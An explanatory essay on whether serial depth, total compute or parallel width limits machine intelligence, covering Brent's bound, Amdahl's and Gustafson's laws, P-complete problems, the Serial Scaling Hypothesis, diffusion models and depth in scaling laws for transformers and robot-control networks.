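# Serial Depth and Parallel Width as Limits on Machine Intelligence

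## Total compute, serial depth and elapsed time

Total compute, or work, is the number of operations a computation performs, whether in sequence or in parallel. In AI it is usually measured in FLOPs, which are single floating-point operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Two computations with the same total compute can have very different depths, and so benefit very differently from extra chips, which supply more operations per second but do not shorten the chain.

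AI has grown largely by running more chips in parallel, so it matters how much of the computation behind intelligent behaviour can run in parallel. Published figures are not much help in judging this. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) object that the scaling literature commonly reports compute as a single FLOP total, which combines serial depth with parallel width, the number of operations that can usefully run at the same time.

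### Work, depth and width

Marking 300 exam scripts at ten minutes each takes one teacher 50 hours, but 300 teachers can finish in ten minutes. Suppose instead that authors take turns writing a story of 300 paragraphs, each spending ten minutes reading the latest paragraph and adding another. This also takes 50 hours of labour, but adding authors does not make it faster, because each has to wait for the previous paragraph. If ten minutes counts as one step, both jobs have a work of 300. The marking has depth 1 and width 300, and the story has depth 300 and width 1.

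Most computations lie somewhere between, and a dependency graph shows where. Each operation is a dot, and an arrow runs from one dot to another if the second operation uses the first one's result. Blelloch and Maggs, in *Parallel Algorithms*, give the example of adding 16 numbers. Adding them in pairs takes eight independent additions. Four more additions combine the eight results, two combine those four, and one last addition gives the total. The graph has 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 dots, so the work is 15, and its longest path passes through four dots, so the depth is 4. Keeping a running total also takes 15 additions, but each one after the first needs the result of the one before, so the depth is 15. With a million numbers, adding in pairs has a depth of 20 and keeping a running total has a depth of 999,999.

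Depth in this sense belongs to a method of solving a problem. It is harder to establish that the problem itself is deep, because a shallower method may exist that nobody has found. The tree works because addition is associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms does not change the sum. *The Work-Span Cost Model*, a set of lecture notes (Westrick, 2025), gives a less obvious example, which is to find the largest total one can reach in a list of positive and negative numbers by starting at the beginning and stopping anywhere. The list can be split in half, even though the best stretch may run past the middle, if the method also computes each half's full total. The answer is then either the best total from the left half or the left half's full total plus the best total from the right, whichever is larger. This small amount of extra work makes a computation that looked serial shallow, so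 a task's appearance does not establish that it must proceed step by step.

### How much do extra processors help?

Write W for the work, D for the depth and p for the number of processors, and let every operation take one unit of time. No schedule can finish in less than W/p, the time it takes to share out the work perfectly, and none can finish in less than D. In 1974 Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved that one can come close to both limits at once:

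time on p processors ≤ W/p + D

The bound follows from sorting the operations into D levels, where each level needs only results from earlier levels. A level with s operations takes s/p steps, rounded up, and the rounding adds less than one step per level. Summing over the levels therefore gives at most W/p + D steps. Brent's original bound is slightly tighter, D + (W − D)/p. For the 16 numbers on four processors, the levels take 2, 1, 1 and 1 steps, or five in total. The upper bound is 15/4 + 4 = 7.75 steps, and the lower bound is 4.

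A larger example shows more clearly what happens as machines grow. Suppose the work is a trillion operations, the depth is a million, and each operation takes one nanosecond.

| Processors | W/p (operations) | D (operations) | Shortest conceivable time | Brent's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 1 billion | 1 million | 1 second | 1.001 seconds |
| 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 millisecond | 2 milliseconds |
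| 1 billion | 1 thousand | 1 million | 1 millisecond | 1.001 milliseconds |

Going from a thousand processors to a million makes the computation at least 500 times faster, but going from a million to a billion makes it at most twice as fast. The gains shrink around the point where p equals W/D. Westrick, like Blelloch and Maggs, calls this ratio the parallelism of a computation, and no number of processors can give a speed-up greater than it. Westrick also shows that any schedule meets Brent's bound if it never leaves a processor idle while an operation is ready. The bound is never more than twice the best possible time, so on an ideal machine W, D and p determine the elapsed time to within a factor of two.

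An older and coarser form of the same limit is better known. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against machines with many processors on the ground that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were data-management housekeeping, which had to run in sequence. A special-purpose system might halve that share but would hardly cut it to a third, and the housekeeping alone would then hold the gain to between five and seven times. Amdahl gave no equation. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl’s Law*, supplies the usual one. If a share s of the running time on one processor is strictly serial and the rest divides perfectly, then

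speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

With a serial share of 5%, a hundred processors give a speed-up of 16.8 and a thousand give 19.6. As the number of processors p grows, the second term approaches zero and the speed-up approaches its upper limit of 1/0.05 = 20.

Gustafson wrote down the formula to dispute its use. Three physical simulations at Sandia National Laboratories had serial shares between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's law allows speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 on a machine with 1,024 processors. The measured speed-ups were 1,016 to 1,021, because the problems were made larger to suit the machine. People who get a bigger machine usually run a finer simulation in the same time rather than the old one faster, and most of the added computation is parallel. Counted this way, a machine with 1,024 processors that spends 5% of its time on serial work does about 973 times as much as one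 processor could in that time.

Both calculations are correct, but they serve different purposes. Gustafson's extra processors produce a larger result by the same deadline, while the serial part takes as long as before. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether intelligence is more like a fixed problem that one wants solved sooner or a problem that can grow with the machine.

### Latency and throughput

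Latency is the time from starting a step to having its result. Throughput is the number of results produced per second. A car plant may finish a car every minute even though each car spends a day on the line. Adding a second line doubles the throughput, but each car still takes a day. Blelloch and Maggs draw the same distinction for the networks that connect processors, where latency is the time a message takes to cross the network and bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can send data into it.

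The elapsed time of a chain is its depth multiplied by the latency of one step, so finishing sooner requires either fewer steps or faster ones. Extra chips can sometimes speed up a large step by splitting it between them, but they then have to exchange results, which takes time. Brent's bound does not include this communication time, so on real machines the returns to extra processors can run out before p reaches W/D.

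### Problems that parallelize and problems that seem not to

Computer scientists judge whether a problem itself is deep, and not just a particular method for solving it, by how the time and number of processors it needs grow with the size of the input, n. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary sequential computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The class NC contains the problems that parallelize well, meaning that they can be solved in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of n, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For an input of a million items, the base-2 logarithm is about 20 and its square about 400, so solving a problem in parallel can take far less time than solving it sequentially.

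Sorting is in NC. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) describes a method that gives every pair of items its own processor. All the comparisons happen in one step. A separate addition tree for each item then counts how many others that item exceeds, which gives its place in the order. A thousand items need a million comparisons and about ten rounds of addition. A good sequential sort needs only about ten thousand comparisons, so this method does roughly a hundred times as much work. Better parallel sorts exist, but parallel algorithms often do extra work to reduce depth.

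Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can simulate many by taking their steps in turn. No one knows whether the reverse holds. Greenlaw and colleagues call a problem inherently sequential if it is in P but outside NC, and they say they know of no problem proved to be so. The strongest candidates are the P-complete problems. A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel algorithm for any one of them would therefore give a fast parallel algorithm for everything in P, but decades of searching have produced none. The standard example is the circuit value problem: given a diagram of logic gates and the input bits, find the output bit. The obvious method works through the gates in order, and no one knows a general way to skip ahead. Linear programming and maximum flow, both widely used in industrial optimization,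 are also P-complete, though linear programs with only two variables have fast parallel solutions.

The claim that P is larger than NC is thus widely believed but unproved, and Liu and colleagues list it as an assumption of their argument. Some related conjectures have recently been proved. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), a blog post by a complexity theorist, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on November 23, 2026 that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. That theorem concerns how many operations certain algebraic computations need, and it does not settle whether some problems in P need great depth.

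Even if the conjecture is true, "inherently sequential" is a weaker label than it sounds. An algorithm that cut n steps to the square root of n would leave a problem outside NC and would still be a huge practical gain. The label also describes the hardest inputs and exact answers. As Liu and colleagues concede, a parallel method may handle most of the cases that occur in practice, or come close enough to the right answer to be useful. (Inside NC lie still shallower classes, TC0 and NC1, which matter for networks with a fixed number of layers.)

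### Four chains of dependent steps in AI

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and sends these lists through a stack of layers to produce a probability for every possible next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. Each layer has a very large width because chips can process all the input tokens together. The layers form a chain because each takes the output of the layer below as its input. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, show this order by writing the forward pass as nested functions, one per block of the network.

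The tokens of an answer form a second chain, because the model must pick each token and add it to the text before it can start the forward pass for the next. The model can read the whole prompt in a single pass, since all of those tokens are already there. Writing out its reasoning before it answers, called chain of thought, makes this second chain longer.

Training has its own serial chain of optimizer steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training program computes how a small change in each of the model's weights (its internal numbers) would affect the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. The next step starts from the adjusted weights. Larger batches put more parallel work into each step and reduce the number of steps, but beyond a critical batch size the number of steps no longer falls in proportion. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph identify the dependencies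 between layers and between batches as the two that would have to be turned into parallel work for training to keep growing.

Experiments add more serial steps to research. A laboratory with more machines can run more experiments at once, but it cannot design some experiments until it has the results of earlier ones.

These chains are nested. An experiment may include a training run, which consists of optimizer steps, and each step runs forward and then backward through the layers. When a model writes an answer, the number of layers is multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens passes through a million layers in sequence. At a tenth of a millisecond per layer, that takes 100 seconds. A data centre ten times the size would serve ten times as many users, but each would still wait 100 seconds unless the extra chips made a single layer faster.

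### Which limit binds?

Even if the supply of chips keeps growing, something will limit how capable AI systems become and how quickly they improve, and people disagree over what. A limit binds if relaxing it would bring more progress while relaxing the others would bring little. One view is that serial depth binds, because the hard parts of reasoning, training and research consist of steps that have to happen in order. Another is that total compute binds, because enough operations, arranged in almost any sensible way, produce the capability. A third is that the ability to divide and coordinate work binds, because the parallel width is there in principle, but somebody has to break the problem into pieces, keep the workers from duplicating one another and put the results together.

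The answer may differ among the four chains. A layer takes a fraction of a millisecond, while an experiment can take weeks. Engineers choose the number of layers when they design a model, but the number of experiments that must run in sequence depends on how much each result changes the next question. Coordination is hardly an issue inside a forward pass, where the program fixes in advance which chip does what, but it may be the main issue for a thousand AI agents working on the same research problem.

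## The case that serial depth is the limit

Liu and colleagues give the fullest statement of the view that serial depth is the limit in the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They argue that parallel computation alone is not enough for reasoning, decision-making and modelling systems that change over time, and that progress "requires scaling the amount of serial computation."

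They illustrate this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently by checking the row, column and square of each, but in a hard puzzle the blanks depend on one another. Several easy puzzles may together take as much computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. *Perfect diffusion is TC0* (Liu, 2025) cites an experiment by Wewer and colleagues with a model that turns random noise into digits. The model solved easy puzzles but failed on difficult ones when it worked on all the digits at once, and it did best when it finished one digit at a time.

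Sudoku is an imperfect example of an inherently serial problem. Liu and colleagues write that no algorithm can shortcut a hard puzzle, but nobody has proved this. A solver who is stuck can guess a digit, and different processors can follow different guesses. Sudoku on boards of growing size is also NP-complete, so every known method takes exponentially many operations on the worst puzzles. The hypothesis is about problems in P, where the total work is manageable and the question is whether parallel processing can greatly reduce the time. The claim that some of these problems are inherently serial depends on the unproved assumption that P is larger than NC.

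### Four families of problems

Liu and colleagues name four kinds of problem that they believe are inherently serial: predicting cellular automata, predicting the motion of many bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions.

The evidence is best for cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update by a simple local rule. In Rule 110, each cell holds a 0 or a 1. At every step, a 0 becomes 1 if its right-hand neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. With a suitable starting row, this rule can imitate any computer. Cook recalls in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) that the imitation seemed to need exponential time, and so it did not by itself show that the rule is hard to predict in parallel. Neary and Woods then found a way to do it in polynomial time. Their survey *The complexity of small universal Turing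 machines* (2011) explains that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is therefore P-complete.

Even this problem has plenty of parallel width. The value of one cell after 1,000 steps depends on about a million earlier updates, but these form only 1,000 rows. A parallel machine can update a whole row at once, which makes it up to a thousand times faster than a single processor. But nobody knows how to reduce the 1,000 sequential steps to a few dozen.

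The argument for many-body mechanics is that carefully placed billiard balls can act as logic gates, so a method that could predict every arrangement of balls could also evaluate every circuit. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* proves the corresponding result for two simplified gases whose particles move on a grid. Such proofs show that some arrangements are hard to predict, but not how common those arrangements are. Liu and colleagues extend the idea to video. A model that keeps track of hidden objects only has to update their positions by one frame, but a model that has lost track must simulate everything that has happened since they were last visible. They suggest that this may be why generated videos often break the laws of physics, but they do not test it.

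For sequential decisions, they have a theorem about acting well, described below, and an informal argument about learning to act well. The informal argument is that an unbiased estimate of a strategy's reward requires playing an episode through, because each state depends on the one before. Playing many episodes in parallel makes the estimate less noisy but does not shorten any episode. They also cite an experiment on controlling a simulated humanoid, in which a network with eight layers of 256 units outperformed one with four layers of 4,096 units. The wider network had roughly a hundred times as many weights between its layers, so this is good evidence that width is a poor substitute for depth on that task. It is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, since both networks have a fixed depth and the deeper one may just have learned better.

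The claim about mathematics is the most speculative. One can draw a school word problem as a graph in which each quantity follows from earlier ones, and evaluating such graphs resembles the circuit value problem. Liu and colleagues infer that word problems of unlimited size are P-complete, and that competition mathematics is probably inherently serial too. But a long calculation can have little serial depth. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) gives an arithmetic expression that takes eleven steps when worked out one step at a time, but only three when independent parts are worked out together.

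*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that, on the planning problems it solved, Google's Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, whether the plan was short or long. The paper presents this as support for the hypothesis. The steady rate does suggest that the model works through the plan in order, but there could still be a shallower method that the model does not use.

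### Do diffusion steps add depth?

A diffusion model generates an image or a text by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. At every step, the same network, called the backbone, estimates the score, which is the direction in which to change the noisy sample to make it more probable. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, even hundreds of these steps in a row add almost no serial computation.

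The theorem concerns backbones in TC0, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve if their gates can take majority votes. (One pass of a standard transformer stays within TC0.) The proof starts from a bound by Li and Yan on how far the model's output distribution can be from the correct one:

error ≤ c × (d (log T)³ / T + ε √(log T))

Here T is the number of steps, d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the set of correct outputs, ε is the backbone's average error in estimating the score, and c is a constant.

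1. Suppose that d stays the same as problems get larger, and that ε is small. Then some fixed T, the same for problems of every size, brings the error safely below one half, so the model gives the right answer more than half the time.
2. Each of the T steps is a circuit of fixed depth. Joining a fixed number of such circuits end to end gives another circuit of fixed depth.
3. This circuit still needs random noise. Running many copies with different noise and taking a majority vote makes a wrong answer exponentially unlikely. With enough copies, in proportion to the length of the input, some particular choice of noise gives the right answer on every input of that length. Building this choice into the circuit removes the randomness, and the vote adds only one more layer.

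The whole procedure is therefore in TC0, or strictly in a looser version of the class, because the proof shows that a good choice of noise exists but doesn't give a quick way to find it. The underlying idea is that a diffusion process that will reach the right answer gets close within a fixed number of steps, and later steps only refine the result. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues cite work in which image quality stopped improving at about 300 steps, and distances estimated from a photograph were much the same after 5 steps as after 100.

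Whether the result holds for unlimited steps depends on how accurately the backbone estimates the score. If the estimate is exact, as in Liu's earlier version of the theorem, the result holds for any number of steps. If it has errors, the second term of the bound grows with T, so the bound becomes uninformative for very long runs, and the theorem has to assume that some fixed T is good enough. Liu also proves a converse, in which a backbone that does not have to estimate a score can move the sample in a pattern that simulates any computer. The limit therefore comes from converging on a fixed target, which a step-by-step process does not have to do.

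The theorem mostly does not cover diffusion language models as now used. It assumes an output of fixed dimension, whereas a text can get longer as the problem grows, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Masked diffusion, the popular kind, also works differently, starting with a row of blanks and filling in several at each step. Svete and Sabharwal prove that a similar limit applies if the model chooses blanks at random and estimates every probability perfectly, because it must then be able to fill in the final answer before any of the working. Real systems usually choose which blanks to fill, often starting with those they are most confident about. With that freedom and enough steps and space, a model can write the working first and solve anything that a transformer can solve with a chain of thought. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Coevolutionary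 Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (2025) argues that diffusion models that use continuous numbers instead of blanks can reach TC1, where depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

Masked diffusion models still need sequential steps to gain serial depth. Svete and Sabharwal note that if P is larger than NC, filling blanks in parallel does not help with P-complete problems, which still need a step-by-step solution. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025) adds that a model with room for S tokens cannot solve problems that need more than about S³ sequential steps. So the theorem does not cover the diffusion models that matter most for language, but those models do not contradict the hypothesis, because they solve serial problems by taking serial steps.

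### A decision that needs depth

The theorem about decisions starts from the problem of finding the depth of the deepest gate that outputs 1 in a circuit with alternating layers of AND and OR gates, given the circuit's inputs. Kirousis and Spirakis proved in 1988 that this problem is P-complete, even if the answer only has to be within a constant factor of the correct depth.

Liu and colleagues turn the puzzle into a game. The player sees a circuit with its inputs and a separate chain of k gates that all output 1. On the first move, the player picks a gate from either the circuit or the chain, and the other disappears. The player may then add one gate per turn. The final reward is the depth of the deepest chosen gate if every chosen gate outputs 1, and zero otherwise. The chain is therefore worth k and the circuit is worth the answer to the puzzle, so a good first move depends on knowing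 which is larger.

The player can then be offered the same circuit against chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Suppose it chooses the circuit over a chain of 32 but prefers a chain of 64. If the player is perfect, the answer to the puzzle lies between 32 and 64. If it can only guarantee half of the best possible reward, the answer lies between 16 and 128. A circuit with a million gates needs only 21 such games, and they can all run at once. A fast parallel player would therefore give a fast parallel way to approximate the answer within a constant factor. This is impossible if P is larger than NC, so under that assumption no fast parallel player can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best reward in every such game.

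The game is artificial, and the guarantee fails only in the worst case. The theorem also has a workaround that matters a great deal for AI. Liu and colleagues point out that a long serial learning process might discover a good strategy and compress it into a network that runs quickly. The long serial computation would then be needed only once, in training, rather than at every decision.

### The parallelism tradeoff

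Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) had already proved the TC0 limit for transformers in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, and suggested that "any model architecture as parallelizable as the transformer will obey limitations similar to it". Training on enormous amounts of text is practical only if the number of sequential steps hardly grows with the length of the text, but this also leaves the network few sequential steps in which to compute. If they are right, no new architecture can remove the weakness while keeping the parallelism that made large-scale training possible.

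They called the idea speculative. The limits apply to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, and a transformer may solve the same problems easily when the inputs are short. They also suggested that shallowness might help by steering training towards useful solutions, though they had no evidence for this.

Later work suggests that the tradeoff is gradual. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a text token by token and update an internal state. If each update is linear, a computer can combine the updates in groups, much as an addition tree combines numbers. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, linear RNNs need circuits only about three times as deep as a transformer does. If the updates are nonlinear, the best known parallel method needs circuits 16 to 20 times as deep, even with numbers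 of modest precision. With more precise numbers, nonlinear RNNs can solve P-complete problems.

Merrill and colleagues then trained several kinds of network to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. All of them did well on graphs of up to 100 points, the size they had trained on, but only the nonlinear network stayed nearly perfect on graphs of up to 300 points. On a second task, multiplying long sequences of small matrices, two recent linear designs did almost as well as the nonlinear network, while the transformer did badly. Giving up a little parallelism can therefore let a network compute more. The theoretical differences between these classes of network rest on conjectures, as does the difference between P and NC.

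### Typical cases, approximate answers and harder problems

Liu and colleagues' concessions about typical cases and approximate answers weaken their argument more for some problems than for others. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) describes a way to parallelize recurrent processes with nonlinear updates, which it says had a reputation for being "inherently sequential". The method guesses the entire sequence of states, replaces the process with a linear approximation around that guess, solves the linear version in parallel, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Merrill and colleagues report that for predictable systems the time grows only as the square of the logarithm of the sequence's length. An unpredictable system may need so many repetitions that the method is no faster than running the process step by step. The worst-case theorems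 therefore matter most if the tasks we care about resemble unpredictable systems, and nobody has measured how many do.

Approximation also has a mixed record. The circuit game shows that even a rough answer can need depth. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* finds that some large-scale features of Rule 110 are predictable, but it calls them trivial. Another option is to change the task. Liu and colleagues suggest planning over a shorter horizon, which limits the depth needed and may still be good enough.

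Liu and colleagues' last and perhaps most important concession is that, for problems harder than those in P, the exponential amount of work may matter more than the depth. A puzzle with 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰ possible answers. If each answer is quick to check, checking them all in parallel takes little depth but an impossible amount of work. Searching for a mathematical proof can be similar. They count advanced mathematics as serial partly because the right approach is hard to find, but finding it may depend more on many parallel attempts than on one long chain of steps.

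### What to build, and whether training could turn serial

For models, Liu and colleagues recommend adding recurrence to today's mostly parallel designs, though they warn that deeper and more recurrent networks are harder to train. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), of Google DeepMind, make a similar case in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*. To keep track of a changing situation, a model has to combine its previous picture of it with each new piece of information. In a transformer, the updated picture generally has to sit in a higher layer than the previous one, so a long enough series of changes uses up the layers. Mozer and colleagues want higher layers to feed back into lower ones as the text goes on, but training can then no longer process the whole text at once.

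Liu and colleagues also want benchmarks to treat inherently serial problems as a separate category, to show whether a model improved through more depth or more width. They recommend processors with higher clock speeds and less data movement, such as chips the size of a whole silicon wafer. Current machines are poorly suited to serial work. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025), which adopts the hypothesis and trains recurrent models, describes its workload as close to the worst case for these machines because the chips mostly wait for memory, receive work in small pieces and rely frequently on an ordinary processor.

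These theorems concern trained models. Liu and colleagues looked for similar results about training and found none. At present, a model processes its training texts with very little serial depth. A model with 96 layers can process 32,768 tokens in 96 sequential steps.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* that training could become serial too. A new optimizer might need far less data but be hard to spread across many machines. Recurrent designs that can't be trained in parallel might return. The best results might come from billions of tiny updates instead of hundreds of thousands of large ones, or from choosing each training example based on what the model has just learned. In any of these cases, the main training run might occupy a hundred chips, and the rest of a giant data centre could not speed it up.

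The advantage would then go to whoever had the fastest single machine. Gwern imagines a training run that takes half a year on a chip that finishes each step in one millisecond. A competitor whose chips took 50 milliseconds would need 25 years. But at one millisecond per step, half a year is about 16 billion steps, tens of thousands of times more than Gwern attributes to current training. Gwern puts the chance of such a shift below 25% and thinks progress is more likely to continue with very large data centres, perhaps with more use of search, which usually splits well across machines. Still, Gwern considers the risk large enough to justify a company that spends $100 billion on parallel hardware spending more than $100 million on a hedge, such as options to buy fast serial chips.

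## The case that total compute is the limit

Language models have improved steadily as laboratories used more operations to train them, even though most of the added operations ran in parallel. This record strongly supports investing in very large data centres. If total compute is the limit, a model that fails at a task is usually too small or has seen too little data, and more chips can train a larger model on more data. They can also run many independent attempts at the same question.

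### Scaling laws and the shape of a network

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (another name for weights) and measured their loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. They found three power laws, each of which holds as long as the other two quantities are plentiful:

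- loss ∝ N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- loss ∝ D^−0.095, where D is the number of training tokens
- loss ∝ C^−0.050, where C is the training compute

Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5%. None of the three formulas contains a term for depth. A transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, so a designer can trade layers for width without changing the parameter count. Width here is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 had a loss within 3% of that of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Only networks with fewer than two layers, or with extreme proportions, deviated far from the trend.

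The chain of optimizer steps hardly mattered either. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the best number of steps grows as C^0.03, so a billion times more compute would need fewer than twice as many steps. (Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this in 2022 with their Chinchilla models. They found that data should grow as fast as parameters, which means many more steps unless the batches grow too.)

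These results are the core of the case for total compute, but closing a 3% gap in loss would take almost 50% more parameters, according to the first law above.

Later studies gave depth its own term. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models and found that the loss is roughly

a/width + b/depth + c/data^0.3 + a floor set by the unpredictability of text

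The exponent on depth is uncertain (1.2 ± 0.3). If the formula is right, a designer who adds only width eventually gains nothing, because b/depth does not change. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, calculate that the best width for the same models is about 64 times the number of layers. But any ratio from 20 to 180 increases the part of the loss above the floor by less than 5%, which explains why Kaplan and colleagues saw so little effect.

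Liu and Gore recommend increasing width and depth in proportion, which means the number of layers grows as the cube root of the number of parameters. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small models in 152 shapes and found that the best number of layers grows somewhat faster than that. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, found much slower growth in 30 models.

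| Study | Size of models | Best depth grows as | Layers needed for 1,000 times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahim and Karim | 17 million to 7 billion | N^0.15 | 3 times as many |
| Liu and Gore | mainly the Chinchilla models | N^0.33 | 10 times as many |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.3 million to 50 million | N^0.46 | 24 times as many |

(Fahim and Karim state their result in terms of compute, and the table converts it using their own figure for width.)

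The lowest estimate of useful depth, from Fahim and Karim, is also the least reliable. They report that at about 7 billion parameters, a model with 64 layers did worse than one with 32. But they trained every model at the same peak learning rate and with a single random seed, and they give the deeper model's size as 6.38 billion parameters in one place and 7.08 billion in another. Very deep networks are hard to train, so the effects of poor training settings can be mistaken for a limit on depth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares narrow models with 48 to 512 layers, tuning the learning rate separately for each method and depth. The standard design improved up to 256 layers and got worse at 512, while the paper's new method had a lower loss at every depth. At least part of the limit on useful depth therefore comes from how the models are designed and trained.

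In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared ordinary language models by both the operations and the time used in training. They trained 22 models, with 50 million to 2 billion parameters and 3 to 80 layers, on 350 billion tokens each. For a given number of operations, the deeper models reached a lower loss. Among three models of about a billion parameters, with 8, 18 and 36 layers, the deeper ones also scored better on benchmarks. For a given number of GPU-hours, however, the wider models did better, because wide layers use the chips more fully. McLeish and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their set-up, which did not assign different layers to different chips. Still, a laboratory might choose width for this reason even when depth makes better use of each operation.

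### Does loss hide the value of depth?

Loss is an average over all the words in a text, and most words take little reasoning to predict. If depth matters mainly for the difficult ones, the average will understate its importance.

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with three families of models, of 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Models within a family differed only in how their parameters were divided into layers. The lowest loss came at 5, 12 and 24 layers respectively. They then fine-tuned the models on tasks that combine familiar words and phrases in new ways, such as using "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence when it had only ever been the subject. Deeper models did better even when Petty and colleagues stopped their initial training early so that all the models began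 with the same loss, which means depth had a benefit that loss did not measure. But on three of the four tasks the benefit levelled off after two to six layers, and even the deepest models failed when the sentence structure itself was new.

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from trained models and found a similar split. The early layers mattered most for predicting text and retrieving facts, while reasoning depended on the middle and deep layers.

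Other work suggests that large models waste much of their depth. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers one at a time in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what the model computed for later tokens, which suggests that those layers mostly refine the current prediction. When they matched the layers of a shallow model to those of a deeper one, each layer corresponded best to the one at the same relative position, as if the deeper model had spread the same computation over more layers.

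Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that most layers make small, similar corrections with partly independent errors, which cancel when the corrections are added up. This would explain the 1/depth term, since the average of many noisy estimates improves in the same way. It would also mean that much of the apparent depth is really width, because independent estimates can be computed in parallel. Liu and colleagues allow that layers may form groups with different functions, in which case the real depth is the number of groups in the chain.

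Extra layers are not useless, since Csordás and colleagues also found that deeper models did better among 132 open models, even after controlling for other measures of scale. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found that models with 28 to 64 layers use a similar share of their layers, and that neither harder problems nor training on long reasoning increases the share. But the measurements are rough. One of their measures put the depth used by a single 28-layer model at 1 on school mathematics and 24 on competition mathematics, and they acknowledge that their measures are unstable. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that models used more layers on longer chains of reasoning, most clearly after fine-tuning with few constraints, so unused depth may partly reflect what training rewards.

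The clearest evidence against total compute being the limit comes from robot control. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach goals by trial and error. Liu and Preechakul's group cites the paper's humanoid experiment. Networks for such tasks usually have two to five layers. Increasing the depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance by two to five times on tasks where an arm moves objects, and by more than 50 times on some humanoid tasks. The gains often came in jumps. With 4 layers, a humanoid threw itself towards the goal; with 16, it walked; and with 256, it learned to vault over a wall.

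Total compute cannot explain this, since 8 narrow layers outperformed 4 wide ones in all three environments where Wang and colleagues compared them. They also tested whether deeper networks did better only because they explored more and so collected better data. When a deep and a shallow network learned from the same data, the deep one did much better, but only if a deep network had collected the data.

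The result may not carry over to language models, which already have dozens of layers. It also depends on the learning method. Several standard methods gained nothing from more than 4 layers, and extra depth helped little when the robots learned from a fixed set of recordings.

### Why transformers replaced recurrent networks

Training an ordinary recurrent network on a text of 1,000 tokens involves at least 1,000 dependent steps. Vaswani and colleagues at Google removed this chain with the transformer, which they introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Their larger model trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs and scored 28.4 on a standard test of translation from English to German. Google's recurrent system had scored 24.6 after about the same number of training operations. The transformer was therefore both better per operation and easier to spread across chips. One reason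 is that it can use any earlier word directly, whereas a recurrent network has to store everything it may need in a state of fixed size.

Designers gave up the running state in return, which Mozer and colleagues want to restore. Looping is one way to recover some of the lost depth. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, ran the same block of layers repeatedly, which adds depth without adding parameters. On a graph task, the looped model handled harder problems than those it had trained on, which ordinary transformers could barely do. On two other tasks, it came within two points of transformers with four to six times as many parameters. However, each extra loop takes more time.

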